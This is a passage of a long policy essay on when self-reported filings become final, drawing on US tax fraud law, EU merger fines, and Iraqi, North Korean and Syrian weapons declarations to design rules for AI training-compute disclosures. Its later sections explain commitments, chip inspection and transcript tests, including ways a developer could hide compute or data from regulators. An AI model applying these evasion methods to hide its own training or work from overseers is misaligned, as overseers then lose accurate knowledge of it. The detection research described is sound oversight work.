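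The Court ruled against the taxpayers by eight votes to one. The law sets no time limit for assessing tax on a fraudulent return, and filing an honest one later doesn't change the fact that the first was fraudulent. Justice Blackmun also gave practical reasons. A person who has committed fraud may have falsified or destroyed the records behind the return, so an amended version may not save investigators much work. Investigators also have no particular reason to believe it, since the filer has already lied under penalty of perjury. The IRS must prove intent, which may take more than three years, and a criminal case often delays the civil one.

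Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the ruling made silence the sensible choice, because a taxpayer who confessed would give the IRS evidence and get no time limit in return. Suppose someone had evaded $100,000 in tax and faced a $50,000 penalty. If they filed an honest return, they would pay the $100,000 and remain exposed to the penalty indefinitely, whereas they might never pay either sum if they said nothing. Under Stevens's rule, the IRS would have had three years from the confession to impose the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting partly supports him, because it implies that people need some reward for coming forward.

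The facts of the case favour the majority, however. The Badaraccos corrected their returns only after grand juries had asked for their books. If an honest correction had started a three-year time limit, dishonest taxpayers could have waited until they were investigated and then filed one to limit the investigation. A narrower rule could have started the time limit only for people who came forward before an investigation began, but the statute contained no such rule, and the majority said that creating incentives to confess was a matter for Congress.

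Oddly, the ruling also means that someone who fraudulently files nothing can start the three-year period by filing an honest return late, but someone who files a fraudulent return can't. Stevens objected that the IRS is worse off when there was no earlier return, because it has nothing to compare with the new one. The IRS concluded in a later legal analysis that the three-year period does apply if the taxpayer replaces a fraudulent return with an honest one before the filing deadline. A taxpayer who files a false return in February can therefore get the three-year limit by filing an honest one in March, but generally not by filing it in May.

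The time limit is only part of what a taxpayer considers before confessing. Procedurally Taxing, a blog about tax procedure, describes Gaskin, who filed fraudulent returns for 2008 to 2011 and pleaded guilty to tax evasion in 2015. He was worried about the civil fraud penalty, which Congress has raised to 75 percent since *Badaracco*. That case was little help to him because, under it, later disclosure does not undo a fraud. The IRS's voluntary disclosure practice may also spare people criminal prosecution if they come forward before it starts investigating them. Neither the majority nor Stevens offered data on how many people would confess under each rule, so their disagreement is evidence about the incentives but not about how strong they are.

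A taxpayer who wants certainty sooner can ask the IRS for a closing agreement under section 7121. This signed settlement can cover the taxpayer's whole tax bill for a past period or only particular matters, such as the value of a building. Neither side can reopen it unless there was fraud, malfeasance (official misconduct) or misrepresentation of an important fact, so an ordinary mistake is not enough. The IRS can examine the records first and refuse to sign if they are inadequate. An AI regulator could offer the same arrangement to a developer that opened its training logs, without making every other report final.

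### Merger approvals and false information

Companies planning a large merger in Europe must notify the European Commission and wait for its approval. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 in some cases. If it has serious doubts, it opens a second review that normally lasts 90 working days and can be extended. If the Commission misses the deadline, the merger counts as approved under Article 10(6).

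That rule puts the risk of delay on the regulator, but the review period doesn't start until the notification is complete, and the procedural rules treat incorrect or misleading information as incomplete. The Commission can also suspend the period if a company fails to supply information and the Commission has to order disclosure by formal decision. The companies therefore gain little by answering slowly, and they usually discuss a draft with officials before they notify.

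Under Articles 6(3) and 8(6), the Commission can also revoke an approval if it was based on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible, or if a company obtained it by deceit. The wording on incorrect information does not require intent. After revoking a decision, the Commission can make a new one without the usual time limits. It may separately fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information.

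Facebook received one of these fines over its purchase of WhatsApp. When it notified the Commission of the deal in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match people's Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. The Commission approved the purchase that October. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that such matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company EUR 110 million in May 2017.

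The approval stood because the false statement had not decided the outcome. In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no serious threat to competition. The fine was well under 1 percent of the roughly $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, so a company in its position might accept such a fine as a cost of the deal.

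When General Electric notified the European Commission in January 2017 that it planned to buy LM Wind, a maker of wind-turbine blades, it falsely said that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. Information from outside the company led the Commission to discover that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. The company withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one in February. The Commission approved the purchase in March 2017 and fined the company EUR 52 million in April 2019. The approval stood because it was based on the corrected filing.

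The third fine concerned Merck's purchase of Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals. In 2015 the Commission approved the deal on condition that Merck sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose iCap, a research project on packaging for laboratory chemicals that was closely linked to the business being sold. If it had, the project might have been included in the sale. In 2021 the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich EUR 7.5 million for giving incorrect or misleading information three times, but the approval again stood.

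The Commission sometimes uses its power to revoke. In 1999 it withdrew its approval of a merger between the French drug companies Sanofi and Synthélabo because they had not told it about overlapping businesses in certain narcotics. It later approved the merger again with conditions. Revocation becomes harder as time passes, because the companies may have combined their staff, factories and customer data. A fine is easier to impose, but it does not restore competition.

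### The four regimes compared

The table separates ordinary tax returns from closing agreements, because only the agreements require an official to accept the taxpayer's position.

| Regime | What becomes final | When | Who can check it first | What can still reopen it | Who bears an undiscovered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK company charge | That the required documents arrived on time | When the registrar issues the certificate | Registrar | Little, though a certificate for a nonexistent charge gives no protection and the effect of fraud is unsettled | The company's other creditors |
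| US presidential electors | Which electors a state appointed | When the electors meet, about six weeks after the election | Election officials, candidates and courts | A court order before the meeting | The rightful winner and that candidate's voters |
| US tax return | Usually the amount of tax | Three years after filing, or six for a large omission | IRS, if it chooses to audit | Fraud, at any time | The government, or a taxpayer who paid too much |
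| US closing agreement | A tax bill or particular matters | When the IRS approves the agreement | IRS and the taxpayer | Fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of an important fact | Whichever side the error hurts |
| EU merger approval | That the merger may go ahead | On the Commission's decision, or when it misses its deadline | Commission, with help from competitors and customers | Incorrect information, deceit or breach of an obligation | Competitors and customers |

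### What carries over to training runs

A registration date is a much simpler fact than a compute total. Companies House can see when documents arrive, whereas a regulator has to rely on the developer for the chip records, the counting method and often the decision about which runs belong to the same model. Even the English system went wrong in *Nye*, where the registrar relied on the filed papers for the date the company had created the charge, and that date was false. Almost every number in a compute report depends on the developer in the same way.

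The 2013 version of the English rule is therefore the easiest to apply to training-run disclosures. A regulator could issue a conclusive receipt stating that it had received a particular report on 3 July. This would settle any argument about lateness and stop either side from substituting another version later, but the regulator could still show that the compute total in the report was wrong.

The case for a broader certificate is weak because few outsiders need one. Land buyers rely on registered charges when they pay for property, and they would lose money if a court later overturned the title. A business that builds a product on an AI model may care whether the model is subject to extra duties, but it rarely buys anything based on a FLOP figure, so a closed training-run report would mainly benefit the developer that wrote it.

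Lenders also have a reason to file that AI developers lack. An unregistered charge loses most of its value when the borrower fails, so a lender that doesn't file harms itself. A developer that doesn't disclose a large run may avoid years of expensive duties. A legislature could give developers a similar incentive by exempting only those that file a return stating that they are below the threshold, and treating any developer that hasn't filed as above it until it proves otherwise. That would be harsh on small companies that had never heard of the rule, so they would need a warning and a chance to file late.

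Tax law ties the closing date to the size of the error. In the running example, the true total exceeds the reported one by 37.5 percent, so a compute law that copied the 25 percent test would give the regulator six years to reopen the report. Even the ordinary three years would be enough, because the regulator discovers the error in month 14. But the percentage is a poor guide near the threshold. A run reported at 9.9 x 10^24 FLOP that used 1.01 x 10^25 is only 2 percent over its reported figure, yet the error changes the model's status. A run reported at 3 x 10^25 that used 5 x 10^25 is 67 percent over, but the presumption of systemic risk applies either way. A compute law should give the longer period to any error that crosses the threshold.

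*Badaracco* suggests treating corrections with care. If a false negative return stayed open forever while a missing one could be cured by filing late, a dishonest developer would do better to file nothing. The law could remove that advantage by treating false and missing returns the same. It could also let an honest correction start a new period of, say, six years, if the developer filed it before the regulator began asking questions. The closing-date model gives a reason to make that period long, since a short one would let a developer easily end its exposure once it thought discovery was near.

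The merger cases show how much a regulator depends on outsiders. Officials learned of General Electric's turbine through a third party, and the problem with Facebook's statement emerged when WhatsApp announced a new feature. Fewer outsiders can observe a training run. Customers see the finished model but not the chips used to train it, and competitors can only guess how much computing power it took. A cloud company could expose a large omission by a customer, but when a developer uses its own data centres, there may be no outside company that could do so. Under an approval procedure modelled on merger control, the regulator would therefore need access to the developer's records before the review period began.

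Facebook's approval stood because the false statement did not change the result. The developer in the running example would fail the same test because its error changed the model's status. The regulator would also have less reason to hesitate than with a completed merger, because correcting a model's status doesn't require splitting up two companies. It can require evaluations and better security from that day on, although it can't undo the release of a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

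The merger rules don't settle whether an honest forecast that later proves wrong counts as incorrect information. General Electric misdescribed a product it was already offering to customers, so its statement was incorrect from the start. The developer in the running example gave an honest forecast that became wrong when it added training data. If a rule allowed reopening only for "incorrect information", people could dispute whether it covered that forecast. Paragraph 42 of the EU's AI guidelines avoids most of that dispute by covering changed facts as well as false ones.

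## What arms declarations show about revision and concealment

A tax office can demand a taxpayer's books, but a state that files a false report about its weapons can turn inspectors away. Arms declarations are therefore useful evidence about filers who badly want to hide something and can. Iraq, North Korea and Syria each filed a declaration with an international body by a set date, and each left out something important. Inspectors disputed Iraq's declarations for 12 years and have questioned Syria's for even longer.

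Inspectors ask whether a declaration is accurate, meaning that everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. An AI developer that correctly reports one training run of 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP but doesn't mention a second has filed an accurate but incomplete report.

### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the nuclear declaration, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the rest.

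Iraq met the deadline with a declaration on 18 April that listed chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. A month later it sent a longer list of chemical weapons. Its nuclear declaration was the first to be proved false. In June inspectors caught up with lorries carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air to keep them back. In July Iraq admitted that it had tried to enrich uranium by several methods.

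On 15 August the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the programmes. By then Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and kept few records of doing so. When it admitted this in March 1992, it had no good way to prove how much it had destroyed.

Iraq later filed a series of what it called full, final and complete disclosures. The first one on biological weapons, in May 1992, described only defensive research, and a second followed in March 1995. Meanwhile, UNSCOM had asked Iraq's suppliers about growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, but the country had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, but denied putting them into weapons. It filed a third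 disclosure that summer.

In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq withdrew the third disclosure and blamed Kamel for hiding the truth. It admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents, and it led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found over half a million pages of documents. A fourth disclosure followed in 1996 and a fifth in 1997. An international panel of experts judged the fifth incomplete and technically flawed.

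Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. He was largely right, but after four years of false declarations, the inspectors needed evidence beyond an Iraqi official's word.

### The 2002 declaration and what investigators found later

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the text of Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted on 8 November 2002 to bring them back. The resolution gave Iraq 30 days to file a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". It mentions a "final" disclosure only in its preamble, where the Council deplores Iraq's failure to provide the one demanded in 1991. "Currently accurate" suits a first filing better than "final", because a report can be accurate on its date and still need revision later.

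Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declarations "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with the resolution would be a further material breach of Iraq's obligations. The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Because of the "and", a government could argue that a faulty declaration was not a breach by itself. The UN's summary of the resolution, however, treats any false statement or omission as a breach. In a later draft resolution, published by CBS News, the United States and Britain accused Iraq of both a false declaration and a failure to comply, which would have satisfied either reading. The draft never came to a vote. Paragraph 4 does not distinguish between a lie and a mistake, or explain what would happen if Iraq corrected a declaration.

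Iraq filed a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Twelve days later inspectors told the Security Council that it contained little new information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. In January Hans Blix, the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, gave an example of what was missing. Iraq claimed to have used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix later cautioned the Council against concluding that weapons existed just because Iraq had not accounted for them.

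An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team it sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign that production had resumed, and thought Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992. Over the following years, American and Iraqi troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, all made before 1991. Iraq's last declaration was therefore incomplete, but Iraq was not hiding the arsenal that critics had inferred from the gaps.

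Some of the most damaging information in Iraq's filings was true. Iraq reported that one type of its missiles had flown 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit. Inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and it had scrapped about 70 when the war began.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea filed its first nuclear declaration with the IAEA in May 1992. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the separation happened. The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991.

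The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding waste from the plant. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had discovered a much larger omission through a small false statement, but they could not measure it without North Korea's cooperation.

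### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under the threat of American air strikes. A new member must file a declaration within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. Syria filed its declaration in October, listing about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has since verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country and all 27 declared production facilities.

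OPCW inspectors soon doubted that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. Al-Bab's blog post *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that by September 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times because of what investigators discovered. According to the post, Syria also reported that an Israeli air strike had hit a former production site and destroyed two gas cylinders important to an investigation, then left three OPCW letters about the damage unanswered.

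The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014, seven of which they had resolved by May 2026. In July 2020 the organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle every open issue. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

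In December 2024, the month Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council that 19 issues were still open (OPCW, 2024). Some concerned weapons that Syria might never have declared, and others concerned declared weapons whose fate nobody could verify.

Syria's new government let inspectors in and handed over records. By May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and had visited more than 20. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Some evidence was still disappearing, and Syria opened an investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders that went missing from a location near Aleppo.

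In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that the discovery prompted the new government to amend the declaration in June. The additions were a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, according to Syria's foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights on 9 July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs.

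Syria's declaration may need more amendments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, citing "important progress" on 24 November. She also told member states that earlier that month inspectors had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA.

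### How long the truth took to emerge

The table measures the time from each filing to the evidence or admission that exposed its most important omission.

| Declaration | Filed | What it left out | What exposed the omission | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | April 1991 | Uranium enrichment | Inspectors intercepted equipment | About two months |
| North Korea, nuclear | May 1992 | Earlier and later plutonium separation | Laboratory samples | Months |
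| Iraq, biological | April 1991 | A programme to make biological weapons | Import records, then a defector | More than four years |
| Syria, chemical | October 2013 | Bombs, rockets and facilities | Inspections after a change of government | More than 12 years |

A closing date one year after filing would have left time to catch the nuclear omissions but not the other two. A three-year limit, which is the normal one for American tax authorities, would have had the same result. Even a ten-year limit would have closed Syria's declaration before inspectors found the bombs, unless the rule had an exception for fraud. Syria's earlier amendments would have kept the declaration open only if each had restarted the time limit.

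A regulator would probably face shorter delays than these with an AI company. Iraq and Syria had armies and secret police to guard their secrets, whereas a company's engineers can resign, move to a competitor or talk to a journalist. A regulator with a court order can also enter a data centre more easily than the UN can enter a hostile state. But Iraq changed its account mainly when inspectors obtained information from outsiders, and few outsiders may know about the training runs of a company that builds its own data centres and trains only for internal use.

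Russia has made a version of the argument for finality. Its UN ambassador accused OPCW officials of dragging out the questions about Syria's declaration for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The weapons found in May 2026 are strong evidence against that complaint. Still, keeping a file open is expensive, and a right to reopen reports is of little use to a regulator that can't pay its inspectors. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million and planned to pause its deployments to Syria in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

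### Whether punishment deterred corrections

Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a reason not to correct its declaration. If an official had found an undeclared stock of shells in January 2003 and reported it, the report would have proved that the December declaration was incomplete. A government that expected war over any omission might have preferred to hide the shells.

The evidence that this happened is thin, partly because Iraq had few usable weapons left to report. Iraq also kept adding to its account after December. It dug up fragments of old bombs to support its claims that it had destroyed them, and sent inspectors new papers on anthrax and the nerve agent VX. The clearest case of silence came instead from fear of Saddam Hussein, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and did not tell the inspectors. An engineer who is afraid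 of a chief executive could also stay silent, however lenient the regulator is.

Syria's case is a better, though imperfect, test of rewarding a state for correcting a report. Under a 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure the OPCW had demanded, so settling 15 of 19 issues would not have restored any of them. In November 2025 the member states let the Executive Council restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made". Syria had not completed any of the measures by late May 2026. It amended its declaration in June and regained its rights in July.

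The change of government explains much of this, since the new leaders had no reason to protect Assad's secrets and gained support abroad by exposing them. An AI developer's new owners could be in a similar position. If they discover that the previous management underreported a training run, a penalty would give them a reason to hide it too. A law could waive the penalty for corrections made within, say, six months of a purchase, as long as control of the company had really changed hands.

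### Why completeness is harder to check

Inspectors can check a declared factory by visiting it, but to show that no undeclared factory exists, they would have to rule out every other place where one could be. Syria declared 26 locations, and inspectors now have more than 100 others to consider. They had visited some of those by May 2026, and at least four might have belonged in the original declaration.

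The two questions are connected, though, because an inaccurate detail can expose an omission. UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals needed, and the IAEA compared North Korea's account with the age of its plutonium. A compute regulator could compare the chip-hours available to a developer with the chip-hours in its records.

Suppose a developer owns 20,000 H100 chips, which gives it about 175 million chip-hours a year, and its records account for 160 million. The missing 15 million chip-hours are less than 9 percent of the total, but at 40 percent utilisation they would be enough for about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. They might also have been idle time, repairs or work that nobody recorded.

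Iraq's missing bombs show the danger of assuming the worst about a gap in a declaration, and the North Korean case shows the danger of ignoring one. The OPCW's practice of numbering the issues and resolving them one at a time is a reasonable compromise. A compute regulator could finalize the total for a run whose logs it had checked and leave the question of the missing chip-hours open. It should be slow to treat a negative return as final, because such a return is a claim of completeness.

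### Proposals for declaring training runs between states

No international agreement requires states to declare training runs to each other, but researchers have proposed several ways they could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power checks the notification before granting access to the chips. Like an arms declaration, the notification would begin with the developer's own account, and the board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

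The brief has no procedure for correcting a notification, but the supplier's check could lead to one. If the supplier in the running example had approved only the planned 78 days, the developer would have had to ask for about 29 more to train on its extra data, and the supplier could have demanded a new notification before agreeing. To finish the run, the developer would have corrected its estimate, whatever it thought about the risk of a fine. This wouldn't work for a developer that owned its chips, unless someone else controlled access to them. The board also notes that developers could rent chips in a country outside the system.

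Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national rules. Companies would notify their government of large runs in advance, and this might develop into a requirement for approval. To catch undeclared runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres used their chips, and the findings of later inspections would have to match those reports. This tests whether declarations are complete, because it starts from the chips instead of the developer's list of runs. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules and base any sanctions on culpability, which is more forgiving of honest mistakes than paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441.

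An International AI Agency would then monitor the national systems, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. A country that stayed out would lose access to those chips, much as a lender loses its priority by not registering a charge. The threat would be weaker against a country that could make its own chips or had already stockpiled them.

### How detecting compute differs from detecting weapons

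Computing power is in some ways easier to monitor than weapons material. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods covered by export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A training run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield thinks possible by 2030, could also need 5 gigawatts of electricity, and a data centre that size would be hard for any state to hide.

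Runs near the legal thresholds are much easier to hide. The 3,000 chips in the running example would need only about 4 megawatts, if each used 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. An outsider who noticed the building still could not tell what the chips were doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can follow each other's investment in chips and power but do not reliably know what the chips compute. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a large run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, inspectors would have to monitor small sites as well as large ones.

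A bomb filled with sarin is evidence of a weapons programme wherever inspectors find it, but the chips used to train a model can also be used to answer customers' questions. Chlorine is a closer comparison to chips, because water companies use it and Syria also used it as a weapon. The OPCW therefore asked Syria to declare only the chlorine it did not intend for permitted purposes. That amount is much harder to verify than the total.

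The largest difference between weapons programs and training runs is the physical evidence they leave. Inspectors dated North Korea's plutonium from traces left in the plant, and found a chemical agent in Syrian barrels that had been buried and were falling apart. A chip keeps no comparable trace of how many operations it performed during a training run. The finished model survives, but its developer can copy it to another country in hours, and its size alone does not reveal how much data it was trained on. A past training run therefore poses the same problem as the weapons Iraq destroyed in 1991. If nobody kept good records at the time, even an honest developer may be unable to prove its account.

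Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious work. Most of that work would go into equipment and secure facilities that let inspectors check a computation without seeing a state's or company's secrets. The Scientific Advisory Board reports much wider disagreement about verification built into the chips. Optimistic experts expect it in production after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it impossible. Until such equipment exists, a state that agreed to treat another's training-run declarations as final after a year would mostly be trusting that state's own records.

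## Technical methods for fixing and checking a training record

A developer's records are better evidence if the developer can't change them after filing without detection. A cryptographic commitment provides this protection with little computation, and without the regulator seeing the records. Checking whether the records were true in the first place is much harder. Researchers have tried inspecting chips, repeating small parts of the training, and comparing the developer's account with records that other companies hold.

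### How a cryptographic commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. The developer adds a long, secret random number to its training log, which might list the data, chips and running time for each day. It runs the hash function on both and sends the resulting code to the regulator by the filing deadline. If the regulator later asks for the log, the developer supplies it with the secret number, and the regulator runs the same function on them. If the result differs from the filed code, someone has changed the log.

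In a toy example, suppose a log lists how many billions of tokens were used in each of three weeks of training, and the secret number is 4821. For each week, the developer adds that week's entry to the running code, multiplies the sum by 387 and keeps the last four digits.

| Week | Original entry | Running code | Altered entry | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190 | 6257 | 1,190 | 6257 |
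| 2 | 1,205 | 7794 | 1,025 | 8134 |
| 3 | 1,180 | 2938 | 1,180 | 4518 |

The developer files 2938, a number computed from its training log. If the developer later changes the entry for week 2, the same computation gives 4518, and the regulator can see that the log is not the original.

A developer could beat this formula by also changing week 3 to 840. The code would again be 2938, even though the developer had removed 520 billion tokens from the log. Real hash functions mix the data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A typical code is 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possibilities. Without the secret number, a competitor that obtained the code could try plausible logs until one matched.

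The developer can also commit in a way that lets it reveal one entry at a time. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry with a separate secret number, then hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one code is left. A developer with 1,024 entries could then prove any one of them by supplying that entry, its secret number and ten other codes. The regulator could check the entry for day 80 without learning anything about the entry for day 81.

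A match proves that the log existed when the developer filed the code and has not changed since. The log may still be false, because a developer that leaves out 5 trillion tokens before computing the code can produce a matching log a year later. The code also gives no information about any other run. A dishonest developer might file codes for two versions of the same log and later reveal the more convenient one, so the regulator should accept only one code per run and keep the original if the developer files a replacement. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the code, so the law should treat a log that the developer can't produce as one that it never filed.

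Commitments suit one-sided finality because they fix the developer's account on the day it files. In the running example, the developer could file a code for its plan on the first day and another for the finished log on day 107. When the regulator learned the true total in month 14, it could ask for both documents and see that the run had grown from 13.3 trillion to 18.3 trillion tokens. If the developer had also filed a code each week, the regulator could see when the developer's logs first showed a total above the threshold, which would help the regulator prove its case under a fraud exception.

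### Inspecting the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using the chips that train a model to test whether the developer's account of the training is true. Each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and compute a hash, a short code derived from the model parameters in its memory. The firmware would store the hash, and the developer would keep the parameters. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew them could swap in fake parameters just beforehand.

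The developer also keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order used, and checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during the run). An inspector later picks some of the developer's chips at random, checks them for tampering, and reads the codes stored on them. For each code, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the matching parameters. The inspector can test the transcript by retraining the model between a few pairs of checkpoints.

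Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose the legal limit is 9.9 x 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and a developer with 100,000 H100 chips does a training run twice that size. Inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For a developer with 1,000 chips, seven a year would be enough. The calculation assumes that each chip stores a code every ten days on average.

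A small overshoot is harder to catch because only codes stored after the run crossed the threshold count as evidence. The developer in the running example spent roughly the last 9.7 days of its run above the threshold. Under Shavit's assumption, each of its 3,000 chips had a 62 percent chance of storing a code in that time, so inspectors who examined three of them would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the overshoot. If the developer owned 100,000 chips and the inspectors didn't know which 3,000 it had used, they would have to examine about 123 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

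The proposal also includes two precautions that would help with compute reports. A developer could disguise one long run as several short ones by passing off the parameters at the end of each as the random starting parameters of the next. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from parameters produced by a known random-number generator, which a regulator can check. The developer would also commit to its settings and data before training, when it can't yet know what parameters the run will produce. This would make it very difficult to invent a false transcript that ends with the model's actual parameters. The second precaution doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

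Under this system, developers must commit to a transcript without knowing how the regulator will test it, so the regulator can keep its tests secret and invent better ones later. If there were a closing date, any test invented after it would come too late. But developers would also know when they could delete their checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

Shavit offered a design and a list of unsolved problems, but no experiments. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Companies could publish hashed transcripts without new hardware, but Shavit acknowledged that this would not prove they hadn't trained other models in secret.

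### Checking a transcript without repeating the run

Retraining a whole model to check its transcript would take as much compute as the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need less. They built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing who had trained a model. By then, other researchers had found ways to fool that method.

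The main test uses the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. A regulator can take a small sample of the data and check whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the passages that the developer says came immediately before it. If the developer invented the checkpoint, the effect is missing.

They combined this test with a hash of the training data. Before training, the developer hashes its whole dataset and uses the hash to set both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the dataset produces a completely different order. Training therefore in effect commits the developer to its original dataset, because a cleaned-up version submitted later would imply an order that didn't match the pattern in the checkpoints.

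The main experiments trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens. By the standard formula, this took roughly 6.5 x 10^18 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than the EU threshold. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints from the Pythia model family, with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests used 1.3 percent as much compute as training when they sampled 1 percent of the data. Retraining suspicious segments would take additional compute.

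The tests caught a developer that joined two different runs, because the parameters jumped and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. They also caught one that tried to hide the jump with invented checkpoints, and one that claimed to have used data it had left out.

Undeclared data matters most to a compute regulator because the compute used to train on it also goes unreported. The low-compute test can't find this data because the regulator doesn't have the missing passages. Retraining a segment did detect the addition of 50 percent more text of the same kind, or 5 percent more from a collection of computer code, but the regulator has to choose the right segment. Retraining almost any segment will reveal a large amount of extra data spread through the whole run, while a modest amount in a few segments may go undetected.

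The developer in the running example could not cut the last 5 trillion tokens from its transcript, because the final checkpoint would differ from the model it released. It would have to spread the omission across the run or hide it in a few segments.

Choi and colleagues present these tests as a starting point and do not prove that they are secure. The regulator needs access to the data, code and parameters, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because developers may spend much more compute on it.

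### Recording every update

Methods for detecting undeclared data had improved considerably by September 2026. That month, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) described a system that records a run while it happens. Liu and Sharma designed it so that researchers could trust each other's results, and did not test it on compute reports.

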